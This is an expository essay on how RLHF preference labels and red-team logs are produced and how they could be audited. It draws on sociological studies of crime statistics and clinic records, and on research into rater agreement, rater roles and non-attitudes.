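# Human feedback data as organisational records: how preference labels and red-team logs are made, and how they could be audited

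## Preference labels, red-team logs and official records

Human feedback data are records of people's judgements about what AI models produce. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect them in two main forms. A preference label records a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another, or gives a single response a score. A red-team log records attempts to make a model misbehave and the outcome of each. Developers use both to train and test models. The judgements come from raters, who are paid to judge model outputs. Many raters work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them for the developer.

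Preference labels matter because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. The developer first trains a reward model to score responses to prompts in line with the raters' choices. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that get high scores. No rater needs to see these later responses, because the reward model scores them instead.

An official record is one that an organisation keeps in the course of its own work and that other people later use as data, such as a police crime report or a clinic's patient file. Statisticians and researchers who reuse these records call them administrative data. Sociologists have long argued that such records also reflect the procedures and incentives of the organisation that keeps them. Organisations make similar decisions when they produce feedback data, although a developer orders preference labels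 as data from the start, while a police force would write crime reports even if no researcher used them. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, list the decisions involved in collecting feedback: which raters to hire, whether to use people or AI, what to put in the guidelines (the written instructions that tell raters how to judge), how to settle disagreements, and how to control quality. Developers make these choices in very different ways, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), and their technical reports often don't give the reasons.

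### From a prompt to a row in a dataset

Developers publish little about this process. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that as of 2026 no openly released model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. The closest to a full account is the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 40,476 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in 2025.

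*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) draws its prompts from two public collections of conversations between users and chatbots. Two models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and the team removed prompts and responses that looked unsafe. These steps limit what a label can express, because a rater can only choose among the responses on offer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on everyday chatbot prompts with 21 models. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included one that leaned towards traditional or religious values, so a rater who wanted such an answer would usually have been unable to choose one.

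Scale AI supplied the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference's general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each comparison independently, on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters could not declare a tie, but they could choose a separate option, "neither response is valid". Each rater also explained their choice in a sentence or two. Raters could search the internet but could not use language models.

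The team then cleaned the data. They dropped every comparison in which at least one rater had chosen "neither response is valid". For each remaining comparison, they kept the three votes that were closest together. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the comparison. Otherwise, they averaged the three votes and rounded the result to a whole number to get the overall preference.

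Lambert describes how purchases of this kind generally proceed. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the data then arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. The two sides use the first weeks to calibrate their goals and methods, and buyers expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches. Labels from the first and fifth weeks may therefore follow different rules.

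NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the download page for the data, shows what remains in the published records. In one example row, a user asks for a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence according to certain rules. The row contains the subject area, the programming language, the prompt, both responses, an overall preference of -2, and three individual votes of -1, -3 and -2 with their justifications. Those votes span two points, the widest spread the filter allows. The row does not identify the raters or show how long they took, which version of the guidelines they had, or whether there were originally one or two more votes.

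Training software reduces the row further. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) turns it into three fields: the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. A slight preference of -1 and a strong preference of -3 therefore look identical. Where the overall preference is zero, the code enters the first response as both chosen and rejected. This reduction is common practice. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*, a loader for helpfulness data from the AI company Anthropic, also expects a "chosen" and a "rejected" column.

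*ResponseRank* (2025) uses a richer dataset, MultiPref, which keeps four votes per comparison: two from raters with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It also records the strength of each preference and the time each rater spent. For the training experiments, however, the researchers picked one of the four votes at random to imitate how developers usually collect such data.

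### An entry in a red-team log

The fullest public account of a red-team log is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which released 38,961 red-team attempts on Anthropic's models by 324 US crowdworkers.

A crowdworker began each entry by writing a short description of the planned attempt, then held a conversation with the model, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the crowdworker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one, and these choices became preference labels for a reward model. The researchers did not define "harmful" in the instructions, leaving that to the crowdworkers. At the end the crowdworkers rated their own attempt from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Software then added a second measure, the reward model's lowest harmlessness score during the conversation. Most crowdworkers earned between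 $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five conversations.

The log keeps some things that the preference row loses, and the reverse:

| Information | HelpSteer3 comparison | 2022 red-team attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Text that was judged | Prompt and both responses | Transcript of the conversation |
| Outcome | Overall preference and three votes | Self-rating and automatic score |
| Words from the person | Reason for each vote | Plan for the attempt |
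| Who judged | No | Anonymous number and hiring platform |
| Which model answered | No | Size and type |
| Date or time taken | No | No |
| Version of the guidelines | No | No |
| Other opinions on the outcome | Up to three votes; discarded votes missing | No; later reviewers' topic tags for 1,000 attempts |

The anonymous number let Ganguli and colleagues see that about 50 people had produced roughly 80% of the attempts. A study of which failures are common in this log is therefore largely a study of what those 50 people chose to try. The HelpSteer3 row has no such number, so it does not allow the same check.

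### How a reward model learns from labels

Most reward models rest on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set it out for RLHF. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) - r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)).

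The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Adding ten points to every score wouldn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between the scores.

Training starts from arbitrary scores. For each label, the software computes the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to make that choice more probable. The less probable the choice was, the larger the adjustment. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a vote for A widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B on the same pair, these adjustments cancel out when the gap is almost exactly 1.

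The calculation is the same whether the 27 people who chose B had different values, read carelessly or followed an older version of the guidelines. But random error and systematic distortion affect the result differently. Random errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to average out. If raters hit the wrong button one time in ten, whichever response they prefer, the expected count becomes 68 to 32 and the gap shrinks to about 0.77, but A still wins, and more labels make that ordering more certain. Systematic distortion is error that leans one way. If B is longer, and 25 of the 73 people who would have chosen A on its merits choose B because they take length as a sign of effort, B wins 52 to 48, and more labels with the same bias make that wrong result look more certain.

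### Agreement, reliability and validity

Developers usually check labels by looking at agreement, that is, how often raters give the same label. Raw agreement can mislead, since two people who toss coins will agree half of the time. Researchers therefore correct for chance with a statistic known as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters agree on 80% of comparisons and each picks the first response half of the time, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.6. If both pick the first response 90% of the time, chance would give 82%, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

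Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate the success of 1,000 red-team attempts. Kappa across the reviews and the original self-ratings was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 once the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. The recorded outcome therefore depends to a good extent on who rated the attempt. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report 0.89, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two datasets' figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks and statistics differ and the 0.89 describes votes that had already been through the filter. Wang and colleagues give this filtering as one reason for the high figure. Under their rules, if three raters preferred the first response (-3, -2 and -2) and two preferred the second (1 and 2), only the three close votes for the first would enter the dataset.

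Even honest agreement between raters measures only reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same result. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether they measure what they are meant to, because raters can agree and all be wrong. The JavaScript example partly illustrates the difference. All three votes favoured the first program, but in a companion set of written feedback on that program, one rater judged the code fully correct while another complained that it failed to reverse the words and the letters, although it does both.

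Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask whether labels express preferences at all before combining them, since people readily answer questions on which they hold no opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove the new verdicts right, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on which raters are kept.

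### Human labels in 2026

Human labels no longer dominate every part of training. Where a computer can check an answer, for instance by running a program against tests, developers reward correct answers directly. *PaperGym* (2026) calls these verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that they need a clear right answer. Much of what people ask of a chatbot has none. For such tasks, developers can give an AI judge a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric, and turn the judge's scores into a reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

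NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning, followed by a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the verifiable-reward stage also covers chat and safety, where one might have expected human labels. For RLHF, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a large language model trained by the HelpSteer3 method as the reward model, and has it compare every pair of responses to a prompt. Human judgements still influence such a system indirectly, through the reward model's training, and an error in them can spread through every comparison the reward model makes.

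Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Human comparisons are still plentiful in openly released data. The set from Zhang and colleagues alone contains 233,319, from raters in five countries.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, the pattern of votes also differs by vendor. In the three subsets that Scale AI managed, votes cluster around "better" on one side or the other, while in the subset that Translated managed, they cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the two responses were closer in quality. Because each subset went to a single vendor, it is impossible to tell from the published votes which explanation is right. With preference labels and red-team logs generally, it is similarly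 unclear how much of a dataset reflects the people whose values it is supposed to capture, or the model under test, and how much reflects the organisation that recorded it.

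## What sociologists found when they studied official records

Sociologists had the same doubt about crime statistics in the 1960s. An encyclopedia article, *Crime Rates*, illustrates it with a quarrel in a bar. One man makes a rude remark, another shoves him, and the first man hits back, injuring the second man's jaw. The second man calls the police and wants to press charges, but the first claims self-defence and says the shove was the real assault. The two may agree to drop the matter and the police may let them, or an officer may file a report and make an arrest. The events in the bar are the same either way, but an assault can enter the city's statistics only if an officer files a report.

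### Kitsuse and Cicourel's argument

The American sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel drew a general conclusion from this kind of discretion in "A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics" (1963). At the time, sociologists commonly used official rates to work out why some groups broke the law more than others. Kitsuse and Cicourel's case against this practice has five steps:

1. A crime rate counts entries in a record.
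2. An act becomes an entry only if somebody notices it, decides that it is a certain kind of offence and writes it down.
3. The people who make the entries work for organisations such as police forces and courts, and they apply those organisations' categories and routines.
4. The causes of theft can therefore differ from the causes of recorded theft, and either can change while the other stays the same.
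5. A rate is therefore first of all evidence about the organisation that produced it.

Robert Merton, then the leading American theorist of deviance, had already warned about official statistics. According to djjr-courses' *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics*, a set of course notes on the article, Merton had two technical worries: errors build up between the event and the figure, and agencies measure the wrong things for a sociologist's purposes. Better record-keeping might fix both. Kitsuse and Cicourel thought the main difficulty was that people define deviance differently, which more careful counting would not resolve.

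They wanted sociologists to study the counting itself. They asked how groups come to define some behaviour as deviant, how organisations process the people who behave that way, and how social conditions generate those acts. Even an unreliable statistic is useful for this kind of research. If one police force records half as many assaults as its neighbour because its officers treat bar fights as private quarrels, the figures mislead anyone studying violence, but the difference is a finding about how the police work.

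Critics dispute the fifth step, and an example shows why. Suppose that 1,000 thefts occur in each of two towns, and that the police record 60% of them in one town and 40% in the other. The official figures are 600 and 400, and the whole difference comes from how the police record thefts. If both forces record 50%, the figures compare the towns correctly even though half of the thefts are missing. So the first four steps show that a rate can reflect the organisation that produces it, but only observation can show how far a particular rate does.

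The example also assumes that everyone agrees on what a theft is. *Police Decision-Making*, Pepinsky's review of American research from the 1970s, contrasts two views of police discretion, the judgement that written rules leave to the officer. On one view, offences exist before the police arrive, and officers use discretion when they choose not to enforce the law. On the other, which Pepinsky prefers, officers mostly use it to decide how to treat ambiguous information. Few people would dispute a bank robbery caught on film, but if a man takes office stationery home to write to his friends, it is unclear whether there is a theft to record.

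In *The Social Organization of Juvenile Justice* (1968), Cicourel studied how police and probation officers handled young people, drawing on several years of fieldwork in two Californian cities. The cities were similar in size but recorded very different amounts of delinquency, and Cicourel traced much of the gap to how each police department organised its juvenile work. He also found that officers pictured the typical delinquent as coming from a broken home and having a bad attitude, and that better-off parents could often persuade officers that their own child was different.

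Acting on a picture of this kind can produce records that seem to confirm it. Pepinsky describes research in which juvenile officers were more likely to take formal action against young people who already had a record. This raised the share of official delinquents with previous offences, which officers could then take as proof that a previous offence was a good warning sign. This also makes the records hard to use in testing for bias. One study found that the number and severity of recorded offences explained officers' decisions better than race did. Pepinsky objects that controlling for recorded offences can hide bias if race or class affects which offences the police record and how serious they make them out to be.

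### What observers saw on patrol

Donald Black had observations of events that never reached the files, which Kitsuse and Cicourel's argument lacked. In the summer of 1966, 36 observers accompanied patrol officers in Boston, Chicago and Washington, D.C., covering every shift for seven weeks in each city. They recorded 5,713 incidents. In "Production of Crime Rates" (1970), Black used the encounters between officers and complainants to study when officers wrote an official report. Without a report, the incident would not count among the "crimes known to the police", and detectives would not normally investigate it.

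Officers were more likely to write a report when the alleged offence was legally more serious and when the complainant wanted police action. They were also more likely to write one when the suspect was a stranger to the complainant, and when the complainant was deferential to them or had higher social status. Black found no evidence of racial discrimination in these decisions.

*A Brief Look at Crime Rates* (1974), a paper by the Boston police's Planning and Research Division, cites a study in which officers disregarded about a quarter of the felonies (the more serious class of crimes in American law) that people reported to them. The paper does not name the study, but the influences it lists on officers' decisions, including the victim's behaviour towards the police and desire for legal action, match Black's.

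Some of these influences are easier to defend than others. A force with limited time has good reason to put serious offences first, and a case may not proceed if the victim doesn't want to pursue it. Deference is harder to defend, because a rude person is as likely as a polite one to be telling the truth about a burglary. If some groups are on worse terms with the police than others, crimes against them will be systematically under-recorded.

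While observing patrols in Minneapolis, Pepinsky found that dispatchers influenced the records even earlier. For most offences, officers decided whether to write a report almost entirely by whether the dispatcher had mentioned an offence when sending them out, provided that somebody at the scene confirmed it. The dispatcher had in effect suggested the classification without seeing the incident.

Findings about bias have varied from study to study. Pepinsky suspects that Black might have found an effect of race if he had analysed violence and property crime separately. *Producing Official Crimes* (Maxfield, Lewis and Szoc, 1980) found that the racial make-up and income of Chicago neighbourhoods did not explain differences in police recording. Lum (2010) found that an area's share of Black residents and its wealth did make a difference to a related decision, whether officers downgraded an incident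 to a less serious category, even after controlling for the level of violence. Black studied individual complainants and the other two studies looked at neighbourhoods, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they do mean that a bias found in one organisation, or at one stage of its work, is only a hypothesis about other organisations or stages.

In a paper for a 1965 meeting of the American Statistical Association, Wheeler argued that a crime rate combines the behaviour of offenders, citizens and the police, and that nobody can interpret it without data on all three. *Who Called the Cops* (1973) argues that a victim's decision about whether to report a crime limits what can happen afterwards. The Planning and Research Division gives the example of taxi drivers, who had been robbed about five times on average. Most reported only the first or second robbery, because each report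 kept them off the street for hours and the police had little chance of catching anyone.

Even a telephone system can change the recorded crime rate. In 1973 the Boston police learned that they were losing as many as 600 calls a day because callers could not get through or no car was free. The division estimated that 6% of calls concerned serious crimes. Answering all the lost calls would add up to 36 crimes a day to the record, an increase of 16%, even if the number of crimes committed in Boston stayed the same.

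### Garfinkel and the clinic files

Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology (the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life), began studying official records after trying and failing to collect data from them. He and his colleagues wanted to know how the outpatient psychiatric clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat, and they expected to find the answer in its files. "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter he wrote with Egon Bittner in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), explains why they could not find it there.

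The files almost always gave a patient's age and sex. Most lacked the patient's race, occupation, religion and education, as well as much of the information about how staff had reached their decisions. The information in the files was hard to code, and the researchers' assistants kept having to rely on what they already knew about the clinic to decide what an entry meant. The resulting data on how the clinic worked therefore depended partly on the assistants' assumptions about it.

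Garfinkel thought the gaps arose because staff had sound reasons for keeping the files as they did, not because they were careless. Recording a patient's occupational history took time away from patients, and the benefit went to some future researcher whose question nobody could predict. Staff were also reporting on their own work, and a supervisor could use a detailed entry to judge the person who wrote it. It was safer to write little, and in terms that would fit whatever questions came up later. Staff also wrote for colleagues who knew the patients and the clinic's routines and could fill in the rest.

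For these reasons, Garfinkel distinguished two ways of reading the same file. An "actuarial" reader, such as a statistician, wants every file to record the same information in the same terms, so that it can be added up. A "contractual" reader wants to know whether the clinic and the patient dealt with each other as they should have. For example, a note might record that a patient missed an appointment and that the clinic sent a letter. The note is nearly useless to a researcher studying why patients drop out, because it gives no reason, but it is what a doctor needs if someone later accuses the clinic of abandoning the patient. Garfinkel argued that the clinic kept files mainly for this second purpose, so they could be good evidence that staff had done their duty even if they were bad statistical records.

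Adding more boxes to the form may therefore not help much. Staff would fill them in with the same concerns in mind, and a complete file would be no easier to interpret than one with gaps. Heath and Luff (2000) reversed Garfinkel's title in the subtitle of *Documents and professional practice*, "'bad' organisational reasons for 'good' clinical records".

British general practices had strong reasons to keep complete records. Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh (2015), in *Caring for the patient, caring for the record*, report on 187 hours of observation at two practices in 2007 and 2008. A national scheme tied about 30% of practices' pay to performance indicators that relied on coded patient data, and awarded points for summarising records. At the practice the paper concentrates on, administrators did much of the coding in a back office. They chose codes using their knowledge of medicine, current health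 policy and individual doctors' habits. The administrators worked conscientiously and felt answerable to patients as well as to their employers. But someone who later downloads the codes sees only a list of diagnoses, not how uncertain they were or how much interpretation went into them.

Berg and Bowker (1996), in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, make the stronger claim that the medical record helps to create what it describes. Their example is Mr Wood, a cancer patient in a Dutch hospital whose record ran to some 120 pages. The chart at the front divided each day into eight-hour periods, and nurses took his temperature and pulse on that schedule. A peak on the chart could lead doctors to prescribe an antibiotic, whose effects they then followed on the same chart. On this account, the record cannot mirror the patient, because it organises the treatment. Still, the nurses were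 measuring Mr Wood's temperature, which a different form would not by itself have changed.

### The realist reply

The British sociologist Barry Hindess made that kind of objection in *The Use of Official Statistics in Sociology* (1973). One chapter, *Some Arguments Concerning the Production and Use of Official Statistics*, discusses two criticisms, one about how observers make and record their observations and one about how organisations turn observers' reports into statistics. Each appears to show that official statistics cannot reliably describe any real situation.

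Hindess thought this argument would also discredit the critics' own observations. If an observer's background assumptions make a report worthless as evidence about the world, then a sociologist's report on how police officers or clinic staff behave is worthless too, because sociologists also have background assumptions. He proposed treating statistics as products of a set of categories and the procedures for applying them. A researcher who examines both can judge which questions the figures can help answer. Arrest figures, for example, might be a good guide to how many cases the courts will have to hear even if they are a poor guide to how many people use drugs.

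This reply defeats the claim that official statistics can only ever tell us about the people who make them. It doesn't show that any particular statistic is accurate, which takes a second source. From the late 1960s, American researchers had one in victim surveys, which ask samples of the public what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. Surveys gave criminologists a first estimate of what they call the dark figure, the events that happened but never entered the record. The Planning and Research Division set police counts for eight American cities beside survey estimates:

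| Offence | Police count | Survey estimate | Police count as a share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car theft | 85,966 (probably a misprint for 65,966) | 65,700 | 131% (100% if corrected) |
| Aggravated assault | 24,095 | 37,600 | 64% |
| Rape | 3,090 | 6,600 | 47% |
| Robbery | 34,274 | 78,100 | 44% |
| Theft of $50 or more | 60,714 | 140,700 | 43% |
| Theft of less than $50 | 101,085 | 259,500 | 39% |
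| Burglary | 119,984 | 325,600 | 37% |

The police figures for each offence add up to exactly 20,000 more than the printed total, while the figures for each city add up correctly. A single wrong digit in the car theft figure would explain the difference, and correcting it would bring the police count within 300 of the survey estimate.

The two sources generally agree better on serious crimes, with exceptions. They agree much more closely on serious assaults than on petty thefts, and the division describes homicide, which a victim survey cannot cover, as the crime that people report most fully. Yet they agree least on burglary and most on car theft, which injures nobody. Car owners usually need a police report to claim on their insurance, so the victim's reasons for reporting seem to matter as well as the harm done. The gaps include both crimes that victims never reported and crimes that the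 police heard about but did not record, so the table does not measure police recording alone.

The differences between cities are more worrying than the overall shortfall for anyone comparing places. St Louis police recorded 64,890 offences and Denver police recorded 47,704. The surveys' estimates of the true numbers were about 95,800 for St Louis and 139,800 for Denver, which reverses the order. The police count was 68% of the estimate in St Louis and 34% in Denver, a gap much like the one between the two towns with unequal recording.

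Tyson (1977), in *A Model for Explaining the Discrepancy Between Official Crime Rates and Victimization*, looked for the causes of the gap between police and survey crime rates in large American cities. The two rates rose and fell together, though imperfectly. Tyson concluded that police bias and manipulation were not the main reasons for the gap, and gave more weight to public attitudes, including how visible the police were. This counts against the suspicion that police forces invent their figures. But the study relied on city-level measures, such as the number of police per head, which are a weaker guide to what officers do when someone complains than the direct observation Black used.

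The evidence favours a position between Hindess's opponents and the researchers who took official figures at face value. Crime statistics contain information about both crime and the police, in proportions that vary by offence and by city. Ray Thomas applied the idea to statistics more widely in "Statistics as Organisational Products" (1996). For years, for example, Britain's main monthly unemployment figure counted people claiming benefit, so a change in who could claim would alter it even if nobody found or lost a job.

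Sherman and Glick (1982), in *The Regulation of Arrest Rates*, regard comparison with another measure as the most useful way to decide whether a statistic is good enough for a given purpose. Often no other measure is available at a reasonable cost, so they suggest then finding out how closely the record-keepers follow their own counting rules.

### Four claims about feedback data

The research on official records suggests four claims about preference labels and red-team logs, and evidence could prove each one wrong.

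1. Records reflect the rules. Sherman and Glick found that American police could define an arrest in five ways, ranging from stopping a suspect on the street to filing charges, and that the national manual did not settle the matter. Of 41 state officials responsible for collecting the figures, 27 wrongly believed that an arrest without a written report should not count. Sherman and Glick suspected that confusing rules might distort the figures more than deliberate manipulation did. If the claim holds for feedback data, the same raters will label the same responses differently under different guidelines.

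2. Records reflect the incentives of the people who make them. *Politics of Police Reporting*, a study of Indianapolis from 1948 to 1978, describes how the police became more accountable for changes in the crime rate as they moved from watching the streets to answering calls. Officers who expect blame for a rising rate have a reason to record fewer crimes. For feedback data, the claim predicts that labels will shift when a vendor changes its pay, deadlines or performance measures, even if the prompts and guidelines stay the same.

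3. Records reflect the selection of cases. Black and Reiss, in *Patterns of Behavior in Police and Citizen Transactions*, note that rates for vice and traffic offences depend on police policy and resources, since officers usually have to go looking for them. Pepinsky watched one group of patrol officers enforce traffic law for more than 600 hours. Some were notorious for ticketing drivers and others rarely looked for violations, although supervisors were calling for strict enforcement. The equivalent prediction is that the mix of failures in a red-team log will change with the testers and their assignments, even when the model does not.

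4. Records reflect the reader whom their makers expect. Koopman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *When data drive health*, trace much of what American clinics record to the requirements of health insurers. Anthropology News reports that the makers of electronic health records adopted the "problem list", originally a tool for thinking about a patient's care, mainly as a place for billing codes. Raters may likewise write for the person who checks their work. A developer could test this by telling half of them, chosen at random, that a reviewer will read their explanations, and then comparing both the explanations and the labels.

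## What a preference label is supposed to record

A rater who has to choose between two polite refusals may have had no view on the matter until that moment, so the preference label may not record anything that existed before the question was asked. Police records are different, because a burglary either happened or it didn't, regardless of what the police wrote down. Some cases are harder to classify, such as an employee taking office stationery home, but there was still an event to report, and other people may know about it.

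A record can only be distorted relative to what it is supposed to show. If the police log 600 of 1,000 thefts, 400 are missing. But when 60 of 100 raters prefer response A, nobody can say how many labels are wrong without first deciding what the labels should record. That is easy for the JavaScript program in HelpSteer3, which either reverses the words or doesn't, but much harder for tone, offensiveness or political balance.

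*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard statistical formula in which a label equals a true value plus error. In one version, each item has a single true value, m, and a rater's consistent difference from it, d, is an error. In the other, m is the general view and each rater has their own true value, m + d, so the same difference is part of the truth.

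They tried both definitions on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and two months later the same raters reviewed the labels and explanations blind. When "error" meant departing from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. When it meant a label that the rater later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for those items. The first result is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used patterns in the labels to identify the ambiguous items. Even so, two auditors using different definitions could reach opposite conclusions about which items in this dataset are more likely to have bad labels.

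### Three jobs a rater might be doing

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for raters' judgements, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension model, raters stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every response. A label is wrong if the developer would have decided otherwise, and the developer is free to overrule it. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They said in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and that they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases. They also tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

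The developer can audit such labels by relabelling a random sample and counting how often its labels differ from the raters'. This would catch raters who misread the guidelines or rushed. It could not show that the developer's own judgement was narrow, because that judgement is the standard. The audit also depends on the developer having a settled view, which is doubtful for the edge cases that raters ask about.

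On the evidence model, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, in which case an expert can check each label. It may also be evidence about what a community believes or prefers, in which case the error usually lies in the dataset as a whole rather than in any single label. A rater who isn't offended by a joke hasn't made a mistake, but a dataset in which 80% of raters aren't offended is misleading if only half of the public would say the same. A representative survey could reveal this error, which a measure of agreement between raters would miss.

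On the authority model, raters make a decision instead of reporting on something. Coyne compares a representative group of raters to a small legislature. There is no correct answer for a label to match, although the label must still be a reasonable view of the question. Like a vote, it can be invalid because the rater had no right to take part, was under pressure, or misunderstood the decision. An audit would examine how the developer chose and instructed the raters and whether it counted every vote. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. It requires a random or representative group and a developer that has agreed to accept the group's decisions, which developers seldom do explicitly.

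### One request under each model

An example adapted from Coyne shows how much the models differ. A user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a rap song that contains a slur. Response A prints the slur, and response B replaces it with asterisks. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B, but the developer's policy is to mask slurs.

| Model | Which labels are wrong | What an audit would need |
|---|---|---|
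| Extension | The 60 votes for A | The developer's own verdict on the two responses |
| Evidence about public opinion | No single vote, but the 60–40 split is wrong if the public divides differently | A representative survey with the same question |
| Authority | None because of its content; a vote is invalid if the rater had no standing or did not decide freely | Records of how the developer chose, instructed and paid raters, and of any votes it removed |

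Suppose the vendor drops 30 of the raters who chose A, because they disagreed with the developer's test answers. B now wins 40 to 30. On the extension model this is good quality control, since it removes half the errors. On the evidence model it may turn an accurate picture of public opinion into a false one, and on the authority model it resembles throwing out ballots.

Coyne would use the evidence model for offensiveness and the authority model for whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. For tone, Coyne would mainly use the extension model, because a company may decide how its own product sounds. Using the evidence model for offensiveness is open to dispute, because the people a slur targets may deserve more say even if most people don't mind it. Coyne allows giving minority groups extra weight, but a survey can't determine how much.

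Some of the models can't sensibly be combined. If a developer selects raters because they agree with it, they lose the independence that would give them authority. Evidence and authority are compatible, however. People accept a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be right and because of how the court chose the jurors.

Instructions often don't make the rater's role clear. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standards. Some raters may then guess at company policy while others give their own opinion. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often agree so little. A developer could test this conjecture by randomly assigning raters different versions of the question.

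### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

All three models assume that raters have something to contribute. Ghafouri and colleagues question this using older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic is associated with the idea of constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever seems relevant at the time. One sign of a constructed preference is that people choose one option but then score the rejected one higher.

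A non-attitude contains no information about a rater's values, while a constructed preference contains some but depends on how the question was asked. Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories, genuine preferences and measurement artefacts, which occur when the rater misreads the response or misunderstands the task.

They looked for all four in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 1,500 people's scores for chatb
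responses, many on controversial or value-laden subjects. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 raters judge how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if the same rater's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

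These rates are hard to interpret. The researchers chose 15 points because the shifts in raters' scores have a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of roughly that size. If the shifts were random error following a bell curve, about 32% of them would be larger than 15 points. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same level of similarity, from a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs. Those pairs appear to be matched on prompts alone, so they probably include many good and bad responses to the same question, which should get different scores.

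The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that four of these differed in ways that should affect the score. The other three pairs are better evidence, and on these a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

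The strictest test used 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater had scored exactly the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", which one rater scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
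| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's statement about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This is not much of a finding, because they had decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content. Only four cases involved contested values, the subject that worries them most, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from cases selected for large differences.

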